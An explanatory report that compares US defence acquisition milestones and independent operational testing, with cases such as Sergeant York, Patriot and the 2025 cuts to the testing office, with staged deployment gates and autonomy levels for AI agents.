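# Staged deployment gates for AI agents and the defence acquisition model

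## What is a deployment gate, and why compare AI agents with weapons?

A deployment gate is a point that a system may not pass until specified evidence satisfies a designated decision-maker. For decades, defence ministries have required new weapons to pass such gates before troops use them. AI developers now face similar decisions about AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, using other software as they go, while a person checks some or none of the steps. American defence practice is the easiest to study because the US government publishes its rules, including the paperwork required for each decision.

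### The four parts of a gate

A gate has four parts:

- a question about the system that evidence can settle;
- the evidence that the decider must have before answering;
- the person or body who decides;
- what happens if the answer is no.

The driving test is a familiar example. The question is whether a learner can drive safely without supervision. The evidence is a drive on public roads and, in many countries, an earlier written test. An examiner decides, rather than the learner or the learner's paid instructor. A learner who fails keeps the learner's permit, can continue driving under supervision and can book another test.

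Passing a driving test in a car does not entitle anyone to drive a lorry. Approval of a weapon or an AI agent can be limited in the same way to an operating envelope, which is the stated set of tasks, users, environments and permissions for which the system has been tested and approved. A court can also take a driving licence away, so the decision to grant one is not final.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between testing, evaluation and the determination to field a system, which means putting it into operational use. Testing produces data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation assesses those data against criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule to decide whether to field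 the system. A test report, however thorough, is therefore not a gate unless a decision is attached to it.

### The US acquisition sequence

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, sets out its standard process for acquiring expensive weapons in an instruction, *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020). A programme normally goes through five main decisions on the way from concept to full production.

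| Decision | Question | Main evidence | What a yes opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiel development decision | Does a real need justify looking for a new product? | A validated statement of the need; a plan for comparing alternatives | Study of concepts |
| Milestone A | Is the preferred concept feasible and affordable? | Acquisition strategy, risk assessment, affordability analysis, test strategy | Prototypes and work on immature technology |
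| Milestone B | Have the risks fallen far enough to commit to a full design? | Validated requirements, funding, cost estimates | Formal development |
| Milestone C | Is the design ready for production? | Results of developmental tests and any early operational tests, a stable design, mature software | Low-rate initial production: a small first run that supplies units for operational testing |
| Full-rate production decision | Does the system perform well enough to buy in quantity? | Results of initial operational tests, control of manufacturing, working support systems | Full production |

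Developmental tests check a system against its specification during design, and operational tests have typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Service begins when the first units reach the forces, so it overlaps with production, and lasts until disposal.

A single official, the milestone decision authority, decides at each review. DoD describes that official as "the sole and final decision authority"; boards and staff advise. How senior the official must be depends largely on the programme's expected cost. A programme counts as major if DoD expects it to cost more than $525 million in research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion in procurement, both in 2020 dollars.

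Before companies bid for the development contract, the official also records the specific criteria for Milestone C in a memorandum, including what the tests must have achieved by then. Development ends only when the programme has met those criteria. DoD lets the official tailor the phases and reviews to the product. For ships and spacecraft, it allows Milestones B and C to merge because the first one built is too expensive to use only for testing, so it enters service after testers have evaluated it.

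These reviews have a financial purpose as well as a technical one. DoD wants each to produce "a sound investment decision", made by an official who is spending public money on a contractor's product. An AI developer deciding whether to release an agent, by contrast, is judging its own product and stands to earn revenue from releasing it. Alongside the purchase process, lawyers review whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

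The sequence is slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Since 2020 the department has had six acquisition pathways, and some are much quicker. One covers rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, with a target of five years. Another covers software, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to prefer it for the software in weapon systems. The rapid pathway has also had problems. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes that took it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies.

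The department is revising these rules again under a November 2025 strategy. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the department's training school, shows that the instruction behind the table last changed in November 2021 and the higher-level framework in April 2026. The rules therefore still contain the sequence of milestones, but more programmes are bypassing it.

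### What an agent is

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. An agent in use has four components. The model is the trained network that interprets a request and chooses the next step. Tools are the software through which it acts, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Permissions determine which files, accounts and actions those tools can reach. The fourth component is the people who supervise the agent, with whatever time and information they have. An agent is general-purpose when it is built on a general model and takes on tasks that its developer did not list in advance.

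Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control software) and the deployed system, in which several agents and their operators work inside an organisation. A test of one provides little evidence about the others, and some behaviour appears only in the deployed system. A model that did well on written questions may still misuse a payments account, and an agent that worked well with one attentive supervisor may do worse when that supervisor has to watch twenty agents.

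Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving or checking each action. Suppose an accounts office assigns an agent to pay suppliers' invoices.

- **Suggesting.** The agent reads the invoices and drafts a list of payments. A clerk checks the list and enters each payment in the bank's system.
- **Acting with approval.** The agent enters the payments itself but stops before sending them. The clerk approves or rejects each one.
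- **Acting alone.** The agent pays the invoices as they arrive, and the clerk reads a log at the end of the week.

The model and its skill at reading invoices can be identical in all three arrangements, but the consequences of a mistake differ. If the agent misreads an account number while it is only making suggestions, the clerk has a chance to catch the error. If it acts alone, the money has already been sent by the time anyone checks.

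Feng and colleagues divide the same range into five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI. With the user as operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents while the user plans the work. With the user as consultant, the agent writes the plan, carries it out and comes back for advice. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching is highly autonomous, even though it can do very little. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes other scales that grade agents by task performance or by the agent's own role, so "level 3" may mean different things in different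 schemes.

One agent often runs at several levels of approval at once. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent when it meets something risky, such as an irreversible operation. The organisation that runs the agent can set these differently for each task and tool. For example, an accounts office might let the agent pay regular suppliers small sums unattended but require a signature for any new bank account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, and tighter permissions, adjusted to the risk, in fields such as healthcare. Whoever decides at a deployment gate therefore needs to know which tasks the agent will do, which tools it will use, and what level of approval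 will apply to each.

Some researchers have already put gates between levels of autonomy. Under the scheme in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent cannot promote itself. Promotion requires a person's recorded authorisation and evidence that the agent is competent at a particular skill. If quality drops, the system automatically withdraws the promotion. The scheme has all four parts of a gate, but applies them to one skill at a time.

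### Internal, limited and general release

Developers also decide who may use an agent, whatever its autonomy.

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, often before any public release. Staff may have it write code or run experiments. No customer is exposed to it, but it can reach the company's own systems. In a limited release, the developer gives chosen outsiders, such as testers or particular customers, access on conditions it can enforce, and it can shut off that access if something goes wrong. General release opens the agent to anyone who signs up or pays. Some developers go further and publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so a gate before such a release has to work the first time.

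Defence procurement has a near match for two of these steps. For automated information systems, DoD replaces the small production run with a "limited deployment" and the later review with a decision on "full deployment". Internal deployment has no obvious equivalent, because a missile manufacturer does not use its missiles to run its business. The staff of an AI company, however, may rely on a new agent for real work before any outsider has examined it.

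Policy on AI agents has started to treat release as a separate stage with its own rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "validated deployment", under which the criteria for releasing, updating or withdrawing an agent depend on its autonomy, how sensitive its field is and the scope of what it can do.

### Why compare them with weapons?

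Both fields release systems that act without a person approving each step. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the lack of an operator in continuous control as a key challenge for testers. Responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who design, build and test the machine, and software whose workings nobody can inspect may behave unpredictably in untested situations. An office agent that pays invoices overnight raises the same problems with less at stake. The guidebook does not cover such agents, however, because it excludes commercial systems not meant for military use, as well as business systems and decision aids that do not act physically.

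The two fields have also begun to share suppliers. In June and July 2025 the department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes of advanced AI (Pistillo and Stix, 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*). A year later it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight throughout.

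AI agents still differ greatly from weapons. A weapon has a stated mission and a government buyer who can decline it, while a general-purpose agent goes to many customers, who set it tasks its developer never listed. Developers can also change an agent far more often than armed forces replace a weapon. Weapons are designed for physical destruction, but most of the harm an agent could do is of other kinds.

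### Earlier comparisons

Little published work draws this comparison directly. The closest is by Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions that agents weaken. Testers assume, for example, that they can put bounds on a system's behaviour, that it will stay the same after the test, and that its parts will combine as expected. An agent that keeps a memory may change from one week to the next even if nobody modifies it. Its test results can then meet the procedure's requirements without supporting any conclusion about the system in service. Richard and colleagues think testing can still support narrower claims if the mission has firm bounds and testers measure how much the agent varies from run to run. They describe the decision to field an agent as a "continuing act" that later evidence can overturn. Their evidence comes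 from a review of methods, with interviews and illustrative scenarios, and it concerns military command and control, not civilian release.

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, apply the two kinds of defence testing, developmental and operational, to advanced models bought for national security. They want agencies to write down the results they expect before testing starts. Operational tests would begin with low stakes, few permissions and unclassified information, then widen. A model that showed any worrying behaviour would return to developmental testing. This proposal adapts the defence gate to a general model, but it still involves a government customer, which most releases of agents do not.

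Khlaaf (2025) argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that defence and safety-critical engineering have established thresholds for acceptable risk, and that AI technologists have replaced the methods behind them with weaker, ill-defined alternatives. On this view, a military user should hold a general model to the established thresholds, and an AI company gains nothing of value by adopting the vocabulary of defence testing without its standards.

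Others would apply lessons in the opposite direction. A practitioner writing in Lawfare proposes adapting the AI industry's governance practices for military use. A National Academies study, reported by Federal News Network, was more cautious. It found that the Air Force could learn from carmakers, who feed data from real driving back into their tests, but that military conditions differ too much for it to copy their methods directly. A 2023 article in Breaking Defense drew on flight testing, where the Pentagon's standard for flying qualities came to cover both the aircraft alone and the aircraft with a pilot. The equivalent for an agent would be to test it together with the people who are supposed to supervise it.

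## How does developmental testing differ from operational testing?

Developmental testing starts earlier than operational testing and examines mainly the machine, while operational testing examines the system together with the people who will use it. A weapon programme needs both because engineers correcting a design need different information from officials deciding whether to buy thousands of copies.

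Engineers run developmental tests for the programme office, the team that manages a weapon's design and purchase. They want to find out whether the design meets its specification, the list of technical requirements the contractor agreed to, and what to change if it doesn't. A failure at this stage is often useful because the engineers can still alter the design cheaply.

Congress defines operational tests in section 139 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces. Under that section, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an operational test takes place in the field "under realistic combat conditions" and determines whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the Department of Defense's detailed procedure, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for AI-enabled systems.

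| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The contractor's engineers and government test engineers | An independent test agency within the army, navy or air force |
| Who needs the results | The programme manager, who has to get the design right | The officials who decide on production, and Congress |
| Who operates the system | Engineers and specialist test crews | Ordinary military users with the usual training |
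| What they operate | Parts, prototypes and early versions | Units from the production line, or close equivalents |
| Where | Laboratories, simulators and test ranges, under conditions the engineers control | The field, with realistic terrain, weather and opponents |
| Against what standard | The specification | The mission |

The largest operational test comes just before full production. The department requires the test hardware to be made with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes planned for full production, because a carefully hand-built prototype may work better than factory-made units. Testers must also include the other systems the weapon depends on, such as radios and command posts. Under section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing.

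### Effective, suitable, survivable and lethal

Operational testers give a verdict on up to four qualities, which the Department of Defense defines as matters of degree:

- A system is effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out the required missions, including against an enemy who is trying to prevent them.
- It is suitable if the forces can keep it working in the field. This covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, manuals and the number of people it takes to run.
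- It is survivable if the system and its users can come through an attack, including jamming or a cyberattack, and resume the mission.
- It is lethal if it can destroy its target or stop the target from doing its job.

Section 4171 requires verdicts on a system's effectiveness and suitability. A separate U.S. Code provision, section 4172 (*Major systems and munitions programs*), covers survivability and, for armed systems, lethality. It requires realistic tests and a report before full production.

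A system can meet the specification the contractor promised to deliver and still fail as military equipment. The specification describes the machine, but effectiveness depends on the whole unit that uses it. Engineers also need conditions they can repeat, so a specification may require a detection rate in clear daylight and leave out dusk, smoke and camouflage. It may date from years before the test, when the enemy had different equipment, or omit something that matters, such as the time a tired crew takes to read the screen.

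A system can also fail a developmental test and still meet its users' needs. A drone that flies for five and a half hours fails a specification that requires six, but the shortfall wouldn't affect a unit whose missions last four hours.

### Why Congress created an independent Director

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in September 1983. The office's powers suggest that Congress was concerned about a conflict of interest. A programme manager answers for cost and schedule, and a bad test result threatens both. If the people responsible for the programme also plan and report on the operational test, they have reason to choose easy conditions and describe the results favourably. Congress would then fund the weapon without knowing how well it worked.

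According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the main safeguards were in place by 1989. The law required the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve test plans, barred full production until the Director had reported, and entitled Congress to the same report that the Secretary of Defense received. In 1987 Congress had also prohibited giving the Director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advising the people who run it, so the Director never has to judge a design that the office helped to develop.

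The President appoints the Director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. The President can dismiss the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director can report views directly to the Secretary without anyone else's approval.

Section 4171 gives the independent Director control over part of the process. For a major programme, the Director must approve the operational test plan in writing, including its funding, before testing starts. The Director also decides how many units the department buys for the test, so a programme cannot save money by offering only two or three. After the test, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate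 initial production until the Secretary and the congressional defence committees have that report. The Secretary may attach comments but may not change the text.

The same section also limits the manufacturer's role. Its employees may not help conduct the operational test unless the department plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. A company that helped develop, build or test the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The Director may hire such a company as an adviser only with a written waiver, which the department's inspector general then reviews. However, the Director's independence does not include a separate budget for the tests, because the programme pays for them.

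Section 4231 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code limits the size of the first production run, because a bar on full production would achieve little if the department could buy most of its stock beforehand. The run may be no larger than needed to supply test units, start a production line and allow an orderly increase in output. The official who approves Milestone B, the start of formal development, sets the quantity. If it exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Secretary must explain why to Congress. The rule is looser for warships and military satellites, since a country may buy only a handful of them.

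These laws leave two large gaps. The department can send early units into operational use before the Director has reported, though the Director must then report as soon as practicable after that decision. The report also need not be favourable, so an official who has read that a weapon is ineffective may still lawfully order it into full production.

Congress then has to act on the reports it receives. These include reports on single programmes and an annual report from the Director, due by 31 January. If the annual report is classified or controlled, Congress also receives an unrestricted version. The Director's office had removed its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

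### An invented drone, from test plan to production

Suppose the US Army wants 2,000 unarmed drones that find enemy vehicles and send their positions to an artillery unit. Each drone costs $2 million, so the order comes to $4 billion and counts as a major programme. The specification requires the drone to detect 90% of vehicles from three kilometres away in clear daylight.

The programme manager first sets up a test team that includes developmental testers, operational testers, future users and intelligence specialists. The team writes a master plan for all the testing. The plan contains an integrated decision support key, which matches each coming decision with the test data it will need. The Director must approve both the master plan and the later plan for the operational test.

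Next, in developmental testing, engineers fly an early version of the drone over lorries parked on a test range, and it detects 81% of them. They improve the camera software and try again, and the drone detects 186 lorries in 200 passes, or 93%, which meets the specification. At Milestone C, the decision to start production, the milestone decision authority approves a first run of 100 drones, 5% of the planned total.

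The Army's independent test agency, which reports to the head of the service, not the programme manager, writes the operational test plan. The plan sets a mission target. In at least 80% of attempts, the unit must deliver a vehicle's position to the artillery before the vehicle moves away. The agency sends the plan to the Director at least 30 days before the test, unless they agree on another timetable.

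Reviewers then hold a readiness review to decide whether to start the operational test. They examine the developmental results, the remaining technical risks, the safety certificates and the entry conditions in the master plan. If the drone's radio still overheats, they can delay the test until the engineers fix it, so that an Army unit doesn't spend three weeks testing a drone with a known fault.

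In the operational test, an ordinary unit with standard training flies 50 missions. Other soldiers play the enemy, moving their vehicles, hiding them under nets and jamming the drone's radio link. The manufacturer's engineers stay away because the Army does not plan to deploy them in combat. The agency needs the Director's agreement to depart from the plan. If it loses required data, the test remains incomplete unless the Director grants a waiver.

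The results look like this:

| Step in the mission | Successes | Success rate at this step |
|---|---:|---:|
| The crew launches on time | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| The radio link survives the jamming | 36 of 45 | 80% |
| The drone detects the vehicle | 33 of 36 | 92% |
| The crew delivers the position in time | 26 of 33 | 79% |

The unit completed 26 missions out of 50, or 52%. The same figure comes from multiplying the four rates:

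0.90 × 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.79 ≈ 0.52

Detection stayed above the specified 90% even with camouflage. The drone fell short of the mission target because of late launches, a weak radio link and slow reporting, none of which the engineers had measured on the range.

The test agency reports that the drone is not effective against an enemy with jammers and that its late launches raise doubts about suitability. The Director's staff analyse the same data separately and are free to reach a different conclusion, but in this case they agree. The Director tells the Secretary and Congress that the test was adequate and the drone was not effective.

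The official acting as milestone decision authority can now cancel the order, send the drone back for a better radio and another test, or approve full production anyway. Only some of the earlier steps could have held up the programme.

| Step | Who acts | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental test results | Test engineers | Inform the Milestone C decision |
| Operational test plan | The Director | No operational test until the Director approves |
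| Readiness review | The Army | Can delay the operational test |
| Operational test | The Army's test agency | No full production until the test is complete |
| Test agency's report | The Army's test agency | Informs the Director and the Army |
| Director's report | The Director | No full production until it arrives; its verdict only informs |
| Full-rate production decision | The milestone decision authority | Can stop the programme |

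The Director can therefore insist on a proper test and make sure that Congress hears the result, but the buyer decides whether the result is good enough. There is a reasonable case for this division, because the decision requires knowledge of costs and military needs that goes beyond the test. For example, a drone that succeeds half the time may be worth buying if the alternative is to send scouts on foot. However, the buyer may also have other motives for approving, including the money already spent.

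A smaller drone programme might never need the Director's approval for its test plan. That approval is for programmes on an oversight list, which includes all major programmes and others the Director selects. In February 2026 the list held only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the department's rapid pathway, according to a GAO audit described by Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The others may still have operational tests, but their plans don't get this outside check.

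### Should the two kinds of testing merge?

The Army in the example discovered its radio problem after it had settled the design and built 100 drones. If soldiers had flown a prototype against jammers two years earlier, the contractor could have changed the radio for much less money. The best argument for combining developmental and operational testing is that early redesign is cheaper and technically easier, and the Department of Defense wants realistic test conditions early for this reason. Combined tests can also save flights, targets and time on crowded ranges.

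GAO pointed out in December 2025 that software increasingly drives weapon programmes, yet many of them still follow a slow, linear path. It called for an iterative, integrated approach to testing and wanted developmental and operational testers to help shape a programme's acquisition strategy from the start. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Department of Defense, had gone further in 2024, recommending continuous testing that extends into training and operations.

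Breaking Defense's *To field weapons quicker, Pentagon should improve testing and evaluation process* (2025) reported that the department and the services agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Secretary's office only partly agreed with the three addressed to it. By March 2026, however, GAO had recorded agreement with at least the first of those three, and officials planned to revise the testing policies.

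The department's rules already include integrated testing, in which a contractor or developmental test also produces data for the operational evaluation while still serving its original purpose. If engineers are flying the drone to measure its battery life, for example, soldiers could operate it while the test agency records how quickly they report what they find.

Sharing data in this way requires care, because simply adding the drone's two sets of results together would give a worthless figure. The total would be 212 successes in 250 attempts, or 85%, which is above the Army's 80% target, but most of those successes come from engineers photographing parked lorries. Before collecting integrated data, the test agency must therefore decide which earlier tests could count and set criteria for accepting their results. It must also re-examine data it has already accepted if a later change to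 the hardware or software may have affected them. The main operational test then covers whatever the accepted data do not.

Critics of merging the two kinds of testing worry that operational testers will lose their independence if they work alongside the programme team for years. The usual reply is that independence matters most in the evaluation, and that evaluators can share data and reach their own conclusions. The drone's test agency could use the contractor's flight recordings and still decide for itself whether they are relevant. The Director's staff would then repeat the analysis. Congress has given the Director access to all the department's records and data that the office considers necessary, which would make little sense if using other people's data compromised the office's judgement.

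This reply is convincing only if the evaluators know how the data were produced. A programme manager who controls the early tests can influence which conditions they cover and what the instruments record. An evaluator who first sees the data in a spreadsheet may not know that the crew had rehearsed the route. Operational testers therefore need to attend more of the early tests, which requires more staff time. For software programmes, the department asks these testers to take part in the development process only "as resources allow", and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the Director's capacity for oversight.

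The argument for speed can also lead to the conclusion that the department needs fewer evaluators. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered those cuts, he described some of the office's work as redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former officials replied that the department could lose essential independent oversight. Sharing data can remove duplicate flights, but it does not replace independent evaluation.

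In December 2025 Congress tried to speed up testing while keeping the evaluator. The annual defence act established an alternative testing pathway for new capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. An article in War on the Rocks noted that certain software and fast-moving programmes could have access to such a route but were not guaranteed it. The act also required the Director to ensure that operational testing supports the aims of the acquisition system, and required the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's office to do its job. It did not change section 4171, so major programmes on the standard route still cannot enter full production before the Director reports.

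## Does operational testing catch failures that earlier tests miss?

About half of the American weapon systems that go through operational testing do not receive a fully favourable verdict. Some of these failures reveal problems that developmental testing missed. Many others result from faults that developmental testers had already found but the programme had not fixed, so the failure rate overstates how much operational testing reveals.

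### How often systems fail

The Director's office (DOT&E) gives a middle grade to systems that are only partly effective, suitable or survivable. The table covers the ten years to September 2025 and adds together the counts from DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 and *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Quality | Verdicts | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Effective | 178 | 93 (52%) | 55 (31%) | 30 (17%) |
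| Suitable | 172 | 80 (47%) | 26 (15%) | 66 (38%) |
| Survivable | 144 | 46 (32%) | 37 (26%) | 61 (42%) |

Only about one in six verdicts was that a system could not do its job. Poor reliability and weak defences against cyberattack were more common. The latest year looks worse than average, as the office rated 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable, compared with 7 of 12 suitable a year earlier. But with so few systems, a few programmes can change the rates substantially. The office concentrates on expensive programmes and those that interest Congress, so its rates may not hold for simpler equipment.

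Earlier studies found similar problems. The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) reported that about half of the programmes that had completed their main operational test since 2000 were ineffective, unsuitable, or both. Reliability was the main weakness. Navy programmes did better, averaging 86% effective and 67% suitable across 264 operational test events between 1999 and 2007.

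The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) covers 52 evaluations that the US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sent to Congress for 2006 to 2011. Half the systems missed their reliability threshold and 30% were unsuitable, but the Department of Defense cancelled none of them.

### Faults the testers already knew about

To learn why so many systems failed, the Defense Science Board examined the readiness reviews held just before the main operational test. It found that these reviews usually identified the shortcomings, and that in most cases the official who certified the system as ready knew it might fail. Major suitability problems still rarely delayed the test, because money was short, upkeep had a low priority and troops at war wanted the equipment.

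In the conference talk *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, DiPetto (2008), the Pentagon's deputy director for developmental testing, said that developmental tests also frequently exposed poor reliability, but that schedules and budgets often left no room to fix it. Officials did hold some programmes back from production until engineers had corrected serious faults.

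None of the counts above separates new failures from old ones. If a drone's radio overheats in developmental testing and again in operational testing, the counts include the second failure even though the engineers learned nothing from it. The counts therefore can't show what share of systems passed developmental tests and then failed operational ones. Reporting a repeated failure is still useful to Congress and to the officials deciding on production, who might otherwise never hear of the problem.

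The number of failures that reach operational testing also depends on the quality of the earlier work. During the 1990s Congress cut the department's acquisition workforce, and most programmes stopped the practice of testing for reliability and fixing faults throughout development. Between 1991 and 2007 the Army's developmental test staff fell from 1,836 soldiers to 61 and from 5,610 civilians to 3,076, though contractors partly offset the cuts. The National Research Council reports that the share of operational tests in which major systems met their reliability requirements fell from 41% in 1985–1990 to 20% in 1996–2000.

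That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because weapons were also becoming more complex and the department was changing its contracting rules. The Defense Science Board nevertheless concluded that no amount of testing could make up for neglecting reliability from the start of a programme.

### Sergeant York: a realistic test, held late

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft weapon for protecting tanks and other armoured vehicles from low-flying aircraft and helicopters. It had two radar-aimed 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis. The Army wanted it quickly and bought it under an accelerated strategy that GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) described as unique.

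GAO had raised concerns three years earlier in *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability*. The Army had cancelled the government's reliability tests. Instead, the contractor and the project manager were jointly directing some tests, and the Army's independent agencies would not test reliability until the first production units were available. GAO took the cancellation as a sign that the prototype still had serious deficiencies, and wanted the Army to confirm the gun's reliability before ordering more.

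In 1985 the Army finally tried the gun in mock battles, with crews defending armoured units against aircraft and helicopters. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion, saying the improvement was not worth the further cost. By then helicopters could carry missiles that outranged the gun, so a crew could shoot accurately and still lose the tanks it was protecting. A test of accuracy against nearby targets would not have exposed that weakness.

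The realistic test therefore gave Weinberger grounds to stop the programme, but only after production had started. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists the gun's earlier test failures and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam among the scandals that led Congress to create the Director's office in 1983.

### Patriot: a rare accident with a familiar cause

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but also a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

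The same events give very different failure rates depending on what one divides by:

- **By engagement.** The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.
- **By friendly flight.** Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in every 20,000.
- **By enemy missile.** Patriot destroyed all nine of the missiles it engaged, a perfect score.

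A test that measured only hits on missiles would have missed the danger to friendly aircraft, and a test that included a few hundred friendly flights might have missed it too. Many of the 41,000 sorties went nowhere near a Patriot battery, so the risk to an aircraft within range was higher than one in 20,000. That risk could still have been too low to show up in an ordinary trial.

A Defense Science Board task force found that the Patriot system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The equipment for telling friend from enemy had also performed poorly. Patriot sends a coded query to an approaching aircraft, and a friendly one is supposed to reply with the right code. Crews had little other information for identifying aircraft, because the battery could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors.

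The officers in charge had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An operational test could have exposed this problem if it had used crews with that training and a sky full of friendly aircraft. Such a test is hard to stage. The DOT&E report for 2025 accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat situation and recommends supplementing them with simulations that testers check against physical results.

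The Patriot accidents were rare, but they came from a known identification problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force, which called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why a robust fix had never won enough support. The people responsible for Patriot already knew enough to act, though more testing might have given them a better estimate of the danger.

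### Does testing delay programmes?

Speed was one of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's reasons for cutting the Director's office in May 2025. In his order, he also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. He later gave a broader argument for speed, quoted by Scanlon: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for better equipment are in danger too, so a test that delays a useful weapon may lead to deaths.

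There is some evidence that the way the department organises testing causes delays. The Defense Science Board found in 2008 that planning developmental and operational tests separately lengthened schedules and raised costs. Many operational testers also assumed they could use only data from their own independent tests, which led to duplication. DOT&E now wants to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational tests.

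Defective designs seem to cause much longer delays. A 2008 GAO review of 11 weapon systems, quoted by the National Research Council, found that quality problems had caused billions of dollars in extra costs and years of delay. It named the contractors' poor engineering, including their requirements analysis, design and testing, as a key contributor. For the F-22A fighter, the department had put other requirements ahead of reliability. After seven years in production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million, more than Hegseth's order was expected to save in a year, to address quality problems and bring the aircraft up to its reliability requirements.

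Tests can also appear to cause delays that are due to the faults they reveal. The Navy postponed trials of its AARGM-ER missile, which attacks air-defence radars, while engineers dealt with faults found in earlier tests, FlightGlobal reported. Skipping the trials would have left the faults in the missile, even though the delay looks like a late test on a schedule chart.

The Director's office approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025 and rejected one. It often attached conditions, and negotiating them may take time that these figures don't capture. These studies make it unlikely that independent oversight is the main reason American weapons take so long, but none of them measures how many months the office itself adds to a programme, and eleven systems are a small sample.

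The department has not published an analysis that supports the opposite view. In August 2026 Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking for the studies behind the order and its estimate of savings. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the order was partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence programme.

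### The 2025 cuts and the 2026 audit

Published figures for the staff cut range from about half to three-quarters, mainly because sources differ in how they count the staff before the cut. GAO's figures come from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and the department's come from Military Times.

| Who is counted | Before | After the order | Cut |
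|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Authorised civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts (GAO) | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian staff (the department) | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilian and military staff (the department) | 94 | 46 | 51% |

The office later recovered part of the loss. By January 2026 it had 45 authorised civilian posts, according to GAO.

Its oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and secrecy, counted a fall from 251 to 152. The staff cuts do not explain every removal, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to watch others.

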